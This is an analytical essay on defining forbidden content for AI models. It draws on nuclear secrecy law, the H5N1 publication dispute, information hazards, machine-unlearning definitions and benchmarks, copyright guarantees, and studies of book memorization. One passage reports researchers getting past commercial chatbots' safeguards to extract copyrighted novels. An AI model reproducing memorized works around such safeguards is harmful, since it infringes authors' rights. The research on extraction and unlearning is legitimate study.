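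- They presume that the yields of specific weapons are restricted, but for a US nuclear test they may give a range, such as "less than 20 kilotons".

This is much the same division between science and technique that Congress failed to write into law in 1946. It works better as a presumption because officials can correct a bad result without changing the definition. The yield example also shows that a number can be expressed at different levels of abstraction. A developer could let a model say that the dough needs "a long rest somewhere cool" but withhold the 16 hours and the 12 °C.

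The Code of Federal Regulations also requires officials to weigh how much the information would help terrorists or hostile states against its value for public discussion, education and the economy. They cannot classify new information if they have significant doubt about the need to do so. Only the secretary or deputy secretary of energy can classify private work, and they must do so in writing.

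### The *Progressive* case

The government has sued only one private party for refusing to withhold Restricted Data. Freelance writer Howard Morland wrote an article for *The Progressive*, a political magazine, explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. In February 1979 the magazine sent a copy to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the technical details. Officials answered that a significant part of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those passages so that the magazine could publish the rest. The magazine refused, and the government went to court.

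The offer makes it fairly clear that the government's unit was information rather than wording. The same content in different sentences would still have been Restricted Data, so recasting the passages had to mean removing information.

Morland and the magazine argued that any diligent researcher could find the data in public sources. Warren disagreed for two reasons. The article contained concepts vital to the bomb's operation that he did not find in public sources. Other parts had appeared in scattered places, but Morland had combined them into a more accurate and complete account than any earlier publication. Public sources suggested several possible designs, none of which correctly described the type the United States used.

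A reader who finds several candidate designs does not know which one works, so an article that picks the right one adds a fact missing from all its sources. If five baking websites each recommended a different resting temperature, a reader could find the right one, 12 degrees, without learning that it was right.

Warren thought the article could help a medium-size country build a hydrogen bomb faster by avoiding "blind alleys". He did not consider it a do-it-yourself guide, since building the bomb also takes a large industry and many skilled scientists. To show that a simple idea can be hard to find, he cited a mistake that French physicists made about chain reactions in the late 1930s. Nobody noticed it for about a year, although the missing idea seems elementary in hindsight. AI developers now use a similar measure called "uplift", which is how much more a given user can do with a model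 than without it.

On March 26, 1979, Warren ordered the magazine not to publish the Restricted Data. He saw no reason why readers needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy. Morland replied that ordinary citizens could not form an opinion about nuclear weapons without that information. Warren admitted that the experts' statements showed how "wise, intelligent, patriotic individuals" could hold opposite views on the case.

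The government dropped the case after others published essentially the same information, and *The Progressive* printed the article that November, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*. This is some evidence that the concepts were easier to find than Warren believed. It is hard to say how strong that evidence is, because a lawsuit over "the H-bomb secret" may have encouraged people to look for it.

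### Secrets made of harmless parts

Part of the government's case was that public facts can become dangerous when someone brings them together. The ordinary secrecy rules in *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) similarly let officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal an additional "association or relationship" that meets the standards for classification and that the individual items do not reveal. The unit here is a connection between facts. In the bread case, "16 hours" and "12 °C" are harmless on separate pages, and the sensitive information is that both describe the same stage of the same dough.

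Quist argues that officials should rarely need this power. The Department of Energy has what some call a keystone principle, which forbids dividing classified information into parts that are all unclassified. Quist compares dividing the information to cutting a secret photograph into jigsaw pieces. At least one key piece has to stay secret, or anyone could collect them all and see the photograph. If a collection of unclassified items does reveal a secret, somebody probably made a mistake in releasing one of them.

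Suppose the location of one missile silo is unclassified but the locations of all 500 are classified. That leaves it unclear whether a list of 23 locations, or 499, is classified. Some classification guides classified lists once they were "substantially complete", but Quist objects that different officials would set that threshold in different places, perhaps at 75 percent or 95.

Quist also argues that releasing an unclassified item does no damage, so the total damage from releasing any number of them is zero. This argument is weaker, because facts that are useless separately can be valuable together, like the two halves of a torn map. The keystone principle handles this case better because it requires someone to keep one half secret.

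However, Quist accepts that officials may classify a compilation when the compiler adds expert judgment, for example by choosing the reliable measurements from a larger set, because the compilation then contains new information. Quist compares this to copyright law, which can protect an edited anthology but not a plain telephone directory.

Effort fits the comparison with copyright less well, because hard work alone earns no copyright, while one purpose of secrecy is to make an adversary repeat that work. Officials normally classify scientific data only if publication would save an adversary substantial resources, and the Manhattan Project used 15 person-years of work as a guideline when considering what to declassify. Quist would count only work that needs scientific or technical expertise, so a list that took clerks years to type would not qualify. That seems too strict if the aim is to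 slow an adversary down, since clerical work also takes time.

Courts have been more willing than Quist to accept the compilation theory. In *Taylor v. Department of the Army* (1982), a reporter asked for readiness ratings for the Army's 168 major combat units. An Army regulation treated each unit's ratings as unclassified, and the trial court ordered their release, partly because different people could have requested them one at a time. The appeals court deferred to the Army's generals and reversed. Meanwhile, the Army had changed its regulation to make even a single unit's ratings confidential, as someone applying the keystone principle would have done.

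When a model could give out a dangerous recipe through separate, harmless answers, a developer can block either the combination or one key fact. To block the combination, the system must recognize it in every form, including when it is spread across several conversations. Blocking one key fact is simpler, but it also denies an answer to people who have innocent reasons to ask about it.

### The H5N1 papers

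In 2011 the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) reviewed two unpublished papers on H5N1 bird flu and tried to separate their findings from the methods behind them. One paper came from Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and the other from Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin. Both reported laboratory-modified viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for flu in humans.

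In December the board advised the researchers and journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. NIH (2012), the US health agency that had funded the research, explained that the concern was replication "by those who might wish to do harm". The unit of forbidden content was therefore a description complete enough to reproduce the result. According to Asia Research News' *The NSABB explains its recommendations for influenza papers*, the board expected its advice to keep most of the benefit because the basic results would still alert the world to the threat.

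The board changed its mind within four months, after the researchers revised their papers and supplied more data. In late March the NSABB (2012) voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 for releasing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further scientific review and revision. The Scientist reported that the government agreed in April that both papers should appear in full.

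Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* quotes Kawaoka as explaining that the board had come to understand better what the work meant for public health. If so, the board had underestimated the drawback of its original unit. The specific changes in the virus were among the details that might help someone misuse the research, but they also helped to show how close circulating viruses were to becoming more transmissible, so moving to a more general description removed both uses.

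The reversal is weak evidence about whether the redaction would have worked, because the board was judging revised papers with new information. The way NIH ran the second review was also disputed, as CIDRAP, a disease research center at the University of Minnesota, reports in *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB*. Six members still opposed releasing Fouchier's methods, so people applying the same rule to the same paper disagreed about what to withhold.

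### Data hazards and idea hazards

The board's first recommendation would have withheld the method but published the news that such a virus was possible. Both are what Bostrom calls information hazards, which are risks from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The method is a data hazard, which comes from specific data, such as a weapon's blueprint. The news is an idea hazard, which comes from a general idea, even without a detailed specification.

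The idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb is one of Bostrom's examples of an idea hazard. A suitably prepared team may need only the idea, because it can work out the details itself. Sometimes showing that something is possible is enough to make others try. On this view, the redacted flu papers would still have given a capable laboratory useful information.

A ban on data leaves science and public debate mostly alone, and it works best when the details are hard to rediscover. A ban on ideas protects against more capable people, but it affects everyone with a good reason to discuss the subject.

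The bread recipe gives a rough way to compare the two. Suppose the developer withholds the numbers but lets the model say that a longer, cooler rest improves the loaf. A baker could then try five temperatures, from 8 to 16 °C in steps of two, and four resting times, from 12 to 24 hours in steps of four. One of the 20 loaves will have rested for 16 hours at 12 °C, which are the withheld numbers. The baker would need 20 batches of dough and perhaps a weekend to find them. If each trial took a year and a well-equipped laboratory, withholding the same two numbers would be a serious obstacle.

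Withholding the idea as well would make the baker's search much longer, because nothing would suggest changing how the dough rests instead of the flour or the oven. But the model would also have to avoid telling other people why cool dough rises slowly or why bakeries chill it overnight. Many of them could learn this from a cookbook, so the ban would inconvenience them without keeping the idea from a determined baker.

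Broad bans can also draw attention to what they cover. Bostrom defines an attention hazard as the risk from pointing out a particularly potent idea, even one that is already public. An adversary could do harm in countless ways and would otherwise have to search for the best one. Someone who discovers an attempt at secrecy may conclude that the secret is valuable. His example of a ban that backfired is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to suppress it. A developer who published a precise list of forbidden facts would give readers a similar hint.

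Bostrom outlines two responses to dangerous information but does not say how broad restrictions should be. One response is to decide more carefully which areas of knowledge to promote and which to impede. The other is to keep a firm commitment to free inquiry and accept that it will sometimes do harm. He notes that ignorance is often more dangerous than knowledge, and that secrecy has often served the interests of the people who control it. Both problems get worse as a ban gets broader, so a developer has good reason to start by banning the data, and to ban an idea only when the people the developer most needs to stop could easily work out the rest from it.

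## Forgetting documents or forgetting a subject

A developer who wants to ban the 16-hour rest at 12 °C can define the target as a list of training documents, such as 60 web pages that contain the recipe, or as a subject or behavior, such as giving anyone this resting step. A list is easy to check, but a model can forget every page on it and still give the step if it learned the same numbers from other pages. A subject is closer to what the developer wants, but someone has to decide which pages and answers belong to it. Lists and subjects also need different standards of success.

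### The retrained reference model

When the content to remove is a list of documents, the usual standard for unlearning is a reference model retrained from scratch on everything except those documents, which therefore can't have influenced it. An unlearning algorithm is meant to make the existing model indistinguishable from the retrained one, using much less computation than retraining.

Training is partly random, so two runs on the same data produce slightly different models. The formal definition therefore compares probabilities. Let D be the training data, S the forget set, A the training algorithm and U the unlearning algorithm. A(D − S) is then the retrained model and U(A(D), S, D) is the unlearned one. U achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set R of possible models:

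Pr[A(D − S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] + δ

Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D − S) ∈ R] + δ

Retraining and unlearning must be almost equally likely to produce a model with any given property. The number ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ allows a small extra gap. Suppose ε is 0.1, δ is 0.01, and 20 percent of retraining runs produce a model that recommends a cool rest. Between about 17 and 23 percent of unlearning runs must then do the same. If ε and δ are both zero, the probabilities must be identical.

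A model can meet this definition and still answer questions about the forget set. If the retrained model gets an answer right by generalizing from other pages, the unlearned model should get it right too. The algorithm has to remove only the extra knowledge that came from the listed documents.

How much extra knowledge a model gains from particular documents depends on how far it memorized them. Researchers measure memorization by comparing a model's chance of getting an example right when that example is in its training data and when it isn't. A picture of a cat labeled "chair" scores high, since a model is unlikely to call the cat a chair unless it trained on that picture. One page among a hundred that give the same recipe probably scores close to zero.

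### Untraining and unlearning

Triantafillou and colleagues, in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, call the problem defined above "untraining". They reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole behavior or concept when the forget set contains only some examples of it. If S-full is the set of all training examples of the behavior, untraining should match A(D − S), while unlearning should match A(D − S-full), a model trained without any examples of it.

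One example of the difference between untraining and unlearning uses a dataset of shapes and a forget set of two circles and one star. The original model classifies every shape correctly. After perfect untraining, it still gets the two circles right because it also trained on several other circles, but it gets the star wrong because the dataset has fewer other stars. After perfect unlearning of "being a circle or a star", the model gets all circles and stars wrong, including those outside the forget set, and gets every other shape right. The example assumes that a model trained without circles or stars would fail on them.

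If the model has not memorized the examples in the forget set, untraining them correctly means leaving the model unchanged, but unlearning them could require a large change. An algorithm can also succeed at one task and fail at the other. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments by Goel and colleagues (2024) on corrupted training data, in which methods designed to remove a fully identified set failed catastrophically when researchers had identified only part of the corrupted data.

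Untraining and unlearning also need different tests. In a membership inference attack, a tester tries to determine whether a particular document was in the training data. The tester might find no trace of the 60 listed pages even though the model can still give the recipe because it was also in other pages. That would be a good result for untraining but a bad one for unlearning.

### Why a few examples do not settle the subject

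Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that a forget set smaller than S-full does not uniquely specify the behavior. Two circles and a star are examples of both "circles and stars" and "shapes". Suppose a developer supplies three sourdough recipes with a long, cool rest. They are examples of cool rests, of sourdough, of baking, and of instructions that contain times and temperatures. An algorithm that generalizes beyond the three recipes has to target one of these subjects, but the recipes don't determine which one.

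More recipes of the same kind would not help, because they would fit all the same descriptions. Examples of what to keep are more useful. An ordinary sourdough recipe in the retain set shows that the target isn't sourdough in general, and instructions for chilling pastry show that it isn't every use of cold dough.

Unlearning can also remove content that nobody specified. In work by Zhang and colleagues that the paper cites, a model trained to unlearn the steps for theft could also lose the steps for making a bomb. That is welcome, but the same process could remove something harmless. Some abilities have no clear S-full. A model could learn to detect edges from almost any picture, and Triantafillou and colleagues leave such general capabilities outside their definition.

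### The dispute over the word

Yoon and colleagues make a similar distinction, but they reserve "machine unlearning" for removing the influence of a precisely specified set of documents, which Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining. They prefer terms such as suppression, editing and alignment for other aims.

Their main reason is that a set of documents gives researchers a fixed target and a fixed comparison. What counts as help with bomb-making depends on a company's policy, so two companies could reasonably judge the same model differently. Using one name for both goals also obscures what a method guarantees. Yoon and colleagues point to papers that describe their goal as deleting data but report mainly that the model stopped giving the expected answers.

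Their definition can require a developer to remove a useful capability. If the listed documents gave the model a derived capability (an ability that goes beyond repeating them), and a model retrained without those documents lacks it, the unlearned model must lack it too. But if permitted documents also contain an answer found in the listed ones, the unlearned model should still give it.

One objection is that retraining a very large model just to have a reference is too expensive. Yoon and colleagues reply that researchers can use a substitute, such as the last version saved before the documents entered training, as long as they explain what it fails to capture. Another suggestion is to keep the broad term and qualify it, as in "data unlearning" and "behavior unlearning". Yoon and colleagues would accept this if each label came with a specific guarantee. Triantafillou and colleagues are more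 skeptical because an algorithm given particular documents may erase a whole concept, and it is unclear whether "data unlearning" would describe the procedure or the result.

Much of this dispute is about words, but whether a subject can have an objective standard of success is a real question. A(D − S-full) provides one only after someone has decided what belongs in S-full, which is the policy decision Yoon and colleagues describe. That decision is fairly easy for the sourdough rest, because most pages either state the time and temperature or do not, but for "dangerous chemistry" it is most of the problem.

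### TOFU and the missing reference

A widely used test called *TOFU* (2024) compares unlearned models with a retrained reference. According to *TULIP* (2026), it has 4,000 questions and answers about 200 made-up authors, 20 for each. Because the authors are fictitious, researchers know exactly which training examples mention them and need little compute to train a reference without some of them. TOFU is also an unusually easy case, because the listed examples are all the model's training data about those authors. S and S-full are therefore the same, so the test can't show whether a method would work when they differ.

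TOFU's basic measure is the truth ratio. For each question, researchers take several wrong answers and a paraphrase of the right one, and calculate:

truth ratio = average of P(wrong answer)^(1/length) ÷ P(paraphrased right answer)^(1/length)

P is the probability the model gives to an answer, and length is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in it. The exponent corrects for length, since long answers are otherwise less probable. If the corrected probability averages 0.1 across the wrong answers and is 0.4 for the right one, the ratio is 0.25, so the right answer is more probable than the wrong ones are on average. A ratio of 1 means the corrected probability of the right answer equals the average for the wrong ones.

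Unlearning should match the reference model's ratios, which need not be 1. TOFU compares the two sets of ratios with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The test's p-value is called forget quality, and a value near 1 means that the test found almost no difference. *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* (2024) reports on two versions of a method. One had more ratios close to 1, but the other got the higher forget quality because its ratios were more extreme, like those of the retrained model.

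The original TOFU paper also compared reference models trained on 90, 95 and 99 percent of the data. On the forget data, these pairs scored between 0.77 and 0.99, so the test does identify models that were not trained on the missing authors.

Forget quality has weaknesses even with a reference. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) approximates the score as 2·exp(−nG²), where n is the number of forget questions and G is the largest gap. With a gap of 0.3, the score is about 0.05 for 40 questions but less than one in a trillion for 400, so a good score on a small forget set is weak evidence. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) found that the score also depends heavily on whether researchers use the original answers or paraphrases.

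Some later papers drop the reference. Yoon and colleagues describe studies that use TOFU's questions but judge forgetting by whether the model still reproduces the original answers. Results in *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) show why this can mislead. The paper reports ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the wording matches, where 1 is a complete match. On the forget questions, the original model scored 0.99, and a model retrained without 10 percent of the authors still scored 0.40. Yoon and colleagues explain that a retrained model can give partly correct or reasonable answers that share words with the right ones.

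One unlearning method scored 0.00 on a forget set containing 1 percent of the authors, but its score on the authors it was supposed to retain also collapsed to 0.01. Without a retrained reference model for comparison, the 0.00 looks like perfect forgetting. A model that refuses every forget question would also score close to zero, even if it retained the information. Researchers who drop the reference therefore can't tell removal from suppression, or recognize when a method has gone too far. If the developer only wants suppression, though, a retrained reference is the wrong standard, because it may still give the forbidden answer.

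### A clean model that still draws Mickey Mouse

The image generator CommonCanvas is a real example of a reference model that produces unwanted content, because it drew Mickey Mouse without having trained on unlicensed images of the character. Its developers used roughly 70 million Creative Commons images, according to *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), partly to avoid memorizing copyrighted pictures. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, by Cooper and colleagues, treats CommonCanvas as a retrained reference for a forget set of unlicensed Mickey images, since its training data had no such images to remove.

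In *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026) got pictures of SpongeBob SquarePants from a version of the same model. They argue that this makes a retrained model an unreliable standard. A person whose character the model copies still has a complaint, and removing documents can't resolve it because those documents were never in the training data.

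The distinction between S and S-full suggests another explanation. Some of the licensed images were personal photographs with Mickey in them, so the model still saw Mickey in training even though the unlicensed pictures were excluded. The same may be true of SpongeBob, since a photograph with a Creative Commons license can include a SpongeBob toy. A proper reference for "Mickey Mouse" would have to exclude such photographs too. But someone would then have to decide whether to exclude pictures of mouse-ear hats, and Cooper and colleagues warn that developers might end up removing other cartoon mice.

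Alkhatib and colleagues would avoid the reference by setting limits on outputs. In their (α, β) definition, the model must answer acceptably at least 1 − α of the time on material to keep, and must fail to do so at least β of the time on material to forget. With α at 0.05 and β at 0.99, the model could give the forbidden answer at most 1 percent of the time. A developer may meet these limits by changing the model, adding a filter or both.

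They also argue that a model whose weights are close to a retrained model's may still behave differently. When they flipped the signs of some weights in five image classifiers, changing the weights by at most 2 percent overall, accuracy dropped by 12 to 82 percent. This is a good argument against measuring success by the distance between weights, but it does not refute the (ε, δ) definition, which covers every property of a model, including its outputs.

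An output guarantee holds only if users' questions resemble those in the test. Alkhatib and colleagues accept that people who deliberately probe the model can break this assumption, and they suggest statistical methods that allow for shifts in the questions. Even a 1 percent leak rate can be too high for a dangerous fact, because someone who asks 100 times has a 63 percent chance of getting the answer at least once if each attempt is independent.

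### Near access-freeness

Copyright disputes raise the same question of what a model would have done without a particular work. Cooper and colleagues consider a company that defends an output by showing that its model would have produced something similar without training on the work. They think this defense fails, partly because the remaining training data may contain other copies or adaptations of the work. Random variation between training runs also makes a comparison of models trained with and without the work hard to interpret.

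Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, turned the comparison into a mathematical condition called near access-freeness. For each copyrighted work C, they imagine a "safe" model trained without access to C. The actual model p is k-near access-free if, for every work C, prompt x and output y:

p(y given x) ≤ 2^k · safe_C(y given x)

The same bound applies to the chance of copying, which is the total probability of all outputs substantially similar to C. If k is 10, the actual model can be at most 1,024 times as likely to copy C as the safe model, so a one-in-a-billion chance could rise to about one in a million. The bound is useful only if the safe model is very unlikely to copy C.

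Training a separate safe model for every work would take far too much computation, so Vyas and colleagues split the data in two and train a model on each half. If a work appears in only one half, the model trained on the other half is safe for it. They then build a combined model that gives each output the lower of its two probabilities, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose each model outputs a different memorized text half the time and the two otherwise agree. The combined model never outputs either text, because one of the two models gives it a probability of zero.

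### Verbatim copying and the clean room

Cohen (2026), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proved that this method can still allow verbatim copying. The proof uses a specially designed training algorithm that stores each work in a table under a description of its ideas. When a user enters that description, the model trained on the work returns its exact text, while the model trained without it gives an ordinary answer and has only a tiny chance of producing the same text.

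The memorized text is then the only output that both models could give. The lower of its two probabilities is tiny, but for every other output the lower probability is zero, so rescaling raises the text's probability to 100 percent. This does not contradict Vyas and colleagues' theorem, because their method lets k vary with the prompt, and for this prompt k is enormous.

Fixing k at a small value for every prompt does not solve the problem. Cohen constructed another model that encodes each bit of its training data in a slightly biased coin toss. With k at 0.1, one side comes up about 54 percent of the time instead of 50. The guarantee covers only single answers, so a user who repeats each prompt often enough can tell which side the coin favors and rebuild the entire dataset.

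These are artificial models, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may still be useful in many natural settings. Some experimental evidence also counts against it. Li, Shen and Kawaguchi (2024) raised the chance of a copy from 0.4 to 13.6 percent by repeatedly prompting with an image's original caption, although their version of the protection differed from the original algorithm.

Cohen's replacement takes its name from the clean-room method in software, in which programmers receive a description of what a product does but never see its code. Altai tried something similar when it gave the rewriting of OSCAR to programmers who had never worked on it. The definition compares two situations:

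- In the imagined clean room, the developer removes every document that derives from a work in a way that matters to copyright, then trains the model. A user is "β-blameless" if the chance of producing something substantially similar to the missing work is at most β, whichever work the developer removed.
- In the real world, the model trains on all the data. The training method is "(κ, β)-clean" if every β-blameless user has at most a κ chance of copying any copyrighted work.

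Unlike near access-freeness, the definition covers everything a user does with the model, including repeated prompts. Cohen proved that developers can satisfy it with differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much any one document can affect the model, if the dataset is also "golden", meaning that at most one item derives from any copyrighted work. With 10,000 copyrighted works, ε at 1, δ at zero and β at one in a million, the upper bound on the risk of copying is about 2.7 percent. Cohen considers a golden dataset of tens of thousands of items feasible but expensive, and one large enough to pre-train a general-purpose model "hopeless".

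### A dangerous fact on a hundred pages

If 100 training pages state the 16-hour rest at 12 °C and the developer has found 60 of them, the standards guarantee very different things.

| Standard | What it would guarantee | What it would not guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Untraining the 60 pages | The model behaves as if it had trained on only the other 40 | That it has stopped giving the resting step |
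| Unlearning S-full | The model behaves as if it had seen none of the 100 | That it cannot work out the step from general knowledge |
| Output control | The model rarely gives the step in answer to questions like those tested | The same for questions designed to get around the test |
| Near access-freeness | One answer is at most 2^k times as likely to copy a given page as a safe model's answer | Any useful limit on giving the step |
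| Clean-room protection | Blameless users are unlikely to copy any page's wording | Any limit on giving the step |

Near access-freeness compares a model with a safe model trained without a given document. This comparison is useful for copyright but fails here, because the safe model can still learn the resting time from the other 99 pages. Vyas and colleagues' method could even preserve the fact. If the pages are spread across both halves of the data and the model trained on each half answers "12 °C" 80 percent of the time, the combined model will give that answer at least 80 percent of the time. Vyas and colleagues intend models to be free to use ideas and information from copyrighted works. They recommend grouping documents that share protected content and leaving them out together, but a developer trying to remove a fact would have to group the pages by fact instead.

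Cohen's definition also leaves ideas free to use, including the cooking methods in a cookbook. A developer could adapt the definition by removing from the clean room every page that states the resting step. The adapted definition would compare what a user can learn from the real model with what the same user could learn from a model that never saw the step, which is close to a measure of uplift. The guarantee would cover even a user with bad intentions, as long as that user was unlikely to get the step in the clean room.

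100 pages with the same fact are far from golden. Differential privacy limits the effect of one document to a factor of e^ε, but the standard limit for 100 documents is e^(100ε). With ε at 0.1, the factor rises from about 1.1 to about 22,000. Even if a user had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of learning the step in the clean room, this limit would not rule out the real model revealing it every time.

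## Exact text

The narrowest unit a developer can choose is a string, a particular sequence of characters. An answer breaks the rule if it contains the string. Nobody has to judge what the text means, so two people who check the same answer will agree.

Changing one comma would defeat such a rule, so a developer may extend it to near-copies. This requires a way to measure the distance between two texts and a tolerance, ε. The rule then forbids every text Y for which

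distance(Y, forbidden text) ≤ ε

If the distance is the smallest number of words added, deleted or replaced, a tolerance of zero covers only exact copies. A tolerance of one also covers copies with one word changed.

### Measuring overlap

Many studies measure how much two texts overlap instead of how far apart they are. Let T be the forbidden text, Y the model's answer, and |T| and |Y| their lengths in words. The simplest measure uses the longest common substring, which is the longest unbroken run of words found in both texts:

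substring score = length of longest common substring ÷ |T|

N-gram overlap divides the text into short runs of n words and calculates how many of them reappear:

n-gram overlap = number of T's n-grams also found in Y ÷ number of n-grams in T

ROUGE-L, which researchers developed to grade automatic summaries, allows gaps. It uses the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even with other words in between. If that series has L words, the usual score is

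ROUGE-L = 2L ÷ (|T| + |Y|)

The key sentence of the bread recipe, "Cover it and let it rest for 16 hours at 12 °C", has 12 words, counting "°C" as one, and ten overlapping three-word sequences. Three other versions of the sentence compare with it as follows.

| Version | Substring score | Three-word overlap | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cover it and let it rest for 16 hours at 32 °C" | 10/12 = 0.83 | 8/10 = 0.80 | 22/24 = 0.92 |
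| "Cover it and leave it to rest for 16 hours at 12 °C" | 7/12 = 0.58 | 6/10 = 0.60 | 22/25 = 0.88 |
| "Keep the covered dough at about 54 °F until sixteen hours have passed" | 1/12 = 0.08 | 0/10 = 0 | 2/25 = 0.08 |

These measures compare finished texts. Another one gives the probability that a model will continue a passage word for word. A tester gives the model the beginning of the passage, called the prefix, and multiplies the probabilities of the tokens that really come next:

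p = P(t₁ given prefix) × P(t₂ given prefix and t₁) × … × P(tₙ given prefix and all earlier tokens)

Suppose the prefix is "Cover it and let it rest for" and each word is one token. If the model gives "16" a probability of 0.5, "hours" 0.99, "at" 0.9, "12" 0.6 and "°C" 0.99, the product is about 0.26, so a user who repeated the prompt would get the exact ending about once in four tries. Longer passages are much less likely. Even if every token has a probability of 0.9, the chance of getting 50 in a row is about 0.5 percent.

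A model may also be very likely to produce a near-copy when an exact copy is improbable. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) introduced a way to calculate a lower bound on the total probability of all continuations within a chosen tolerance of the original text. By this measure, 2.57 percent of the Wikipedia sequences tested were extractable from OLMo 2 32B, compared with 1.42 percent when only exact copies counted. For some sequences, counting near-copies raised the probability from zero to more than 0.85, so a test for exact copies alone would have missed text the model was likely to reproduce almost perfectly.

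### Memorized books

Researchers use continuation probabilities to find out which texts a model has memorized. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 200 books on 14 models that anyone can download. They moved through each book ten characters at a time, gave the model 50 tokens, and calculated its chance of continuing with exactly the next 50. They counted a chance of at least 0.1 percent as extraction, which requires an average probability of about 87 percent per token. In books published after the models were trained, almost nothing reached the threshold except copyright notices and popular quotations.

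Most of the models had memorized little or nothing of most books, with large exceptions. The table gives the share of each book's text in passages that a model would continue correctly with at least the stated probability. All three models were trained on a collection that included both books.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, at least 1% | The same book, at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1% |
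|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

A model's average rate of memorization can be low even when it has memorized particular books almost entirely. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6 percent of random passages from the collection, but practically all of George Orwell's *1984*. The results also depended on the length of the prefix, the text the researchers gave the model to continue. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, the extractable share rose from about 12.5 percent with 50-token prefixes to nearly 80 percent with 800-token prefixes. A developer who tests with short prefixes could therefore conclude that a text has been removed when longer prefixes would still extract it.

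Anyone who can supply 50 tokens at every point already has the book, so Cooper and colleagues also gave Llama 3.1 70B just the first few words of *Harry Potter*. They let it continue from its own output, adding only the chapter headings. It generated nearly the whole 304-page book. The similarity score, based on an approximate form of the longest common substring, was 0.992 out of 1.

The safeguards that companies add to the models they sell might have prevented this. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four such systems with 13 books in August and September 2025. They gave each system the opening of a book and, if it continued correctly, kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied directly, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 complied only after the researchers got around their safeguards.

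The researchers recovered 95.8 percent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude, 76.8 percent from Gemini, 70.3 percent from Grok and 4.0 percent from GPT-4.1. Claude also reproduced more than 94 percent of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*, but most experiments recovered 10 percent of a book or less. The settings differed between systems, so the figures can't be used to rank them. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its low score may reflect suppression of memorized text rather than a lack of memorization.

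Ahmed and colleagues counted only matching passages of at least 100 words, after joining matches separated by small gaps, to rule out coincidence. This is sensible for proving that a model has memorized a novel, but a system that perfectly recited the bread recipe, which has only 77 words, would score zero. GPT-4.1 also scored zero on *A Game of Thrones*, although it wrote scenes with the book's characters and an encounter in a dark forest like the book's.

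### *GEMA v. OpenAI*

A German court has ruled that memorized text can be a copy while it is still inside a model. GEMA, a society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. Both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained on them. When GEMA's lawyers asked OpenAI's chatbot simple questions, such as what the lyrics of a named song were, it gave altered but recognizable versions without searching the web. The court, LG München I, ruled mostly in GEMA's favor in *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025).

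Munich's regional court reasoned that the lyrics were too long and complex for the models' answers to match them by chance, so the models must have contained them. German law treats a work as reproduced if it exists in a physical form that people can perceive, even if they need a machine to do so. OpenAI replied that its models hold patterns learned from all their training data and no separate record of any song. The court considered this irrelevant and compared the models to MP3 files, which discard part of a recording and still count as copies. It was enough to the court that a model could generate sequences of tokens that recognizably reproduced the lyrics.

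OpenAI also argued that users can provoke such answers. It had written a riddle with 13 clues whose solutions, joined together, formed lines from two of the songs. The court agreed that a user could steer a model in this way but found GEMA's short questions nothing like the riddle. It held OpenAI responsible for the chatbot's answers as well as for the copies in the models.

OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026). Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) described the ruling as still under appeal in August 2026. By then the same court had also found memorization in a case against the music generator Suno. Its order, as published by Bavaria's legal database Gesetze Bayern (2026), forbids Suno to store the songs in Germany as model parameters.

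### Is memorization copying?

Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026) argue in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* that memorization is neither sufficient nor necessary for copyright infringement. They write mainly about US law, and they reject the idea that extracting a text from a model proves that the model is a copy of that text.

Haviv and colleagues think it is not sufficient, partly because models also memorize things that copyright doesn't protect, such as phone numbers, and partly because the tester often supplies much of the information. A PDF reader can open a file without knowing anything about its contents, but researchers have extracted passages of *The Great Gatsby* by entering other passages from the book. Haviv and colleagues compare this to reconstructing a picture from a scan of someone's brain. The scan contains information about the picture but doesn't establish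 that the brain contains a copy.

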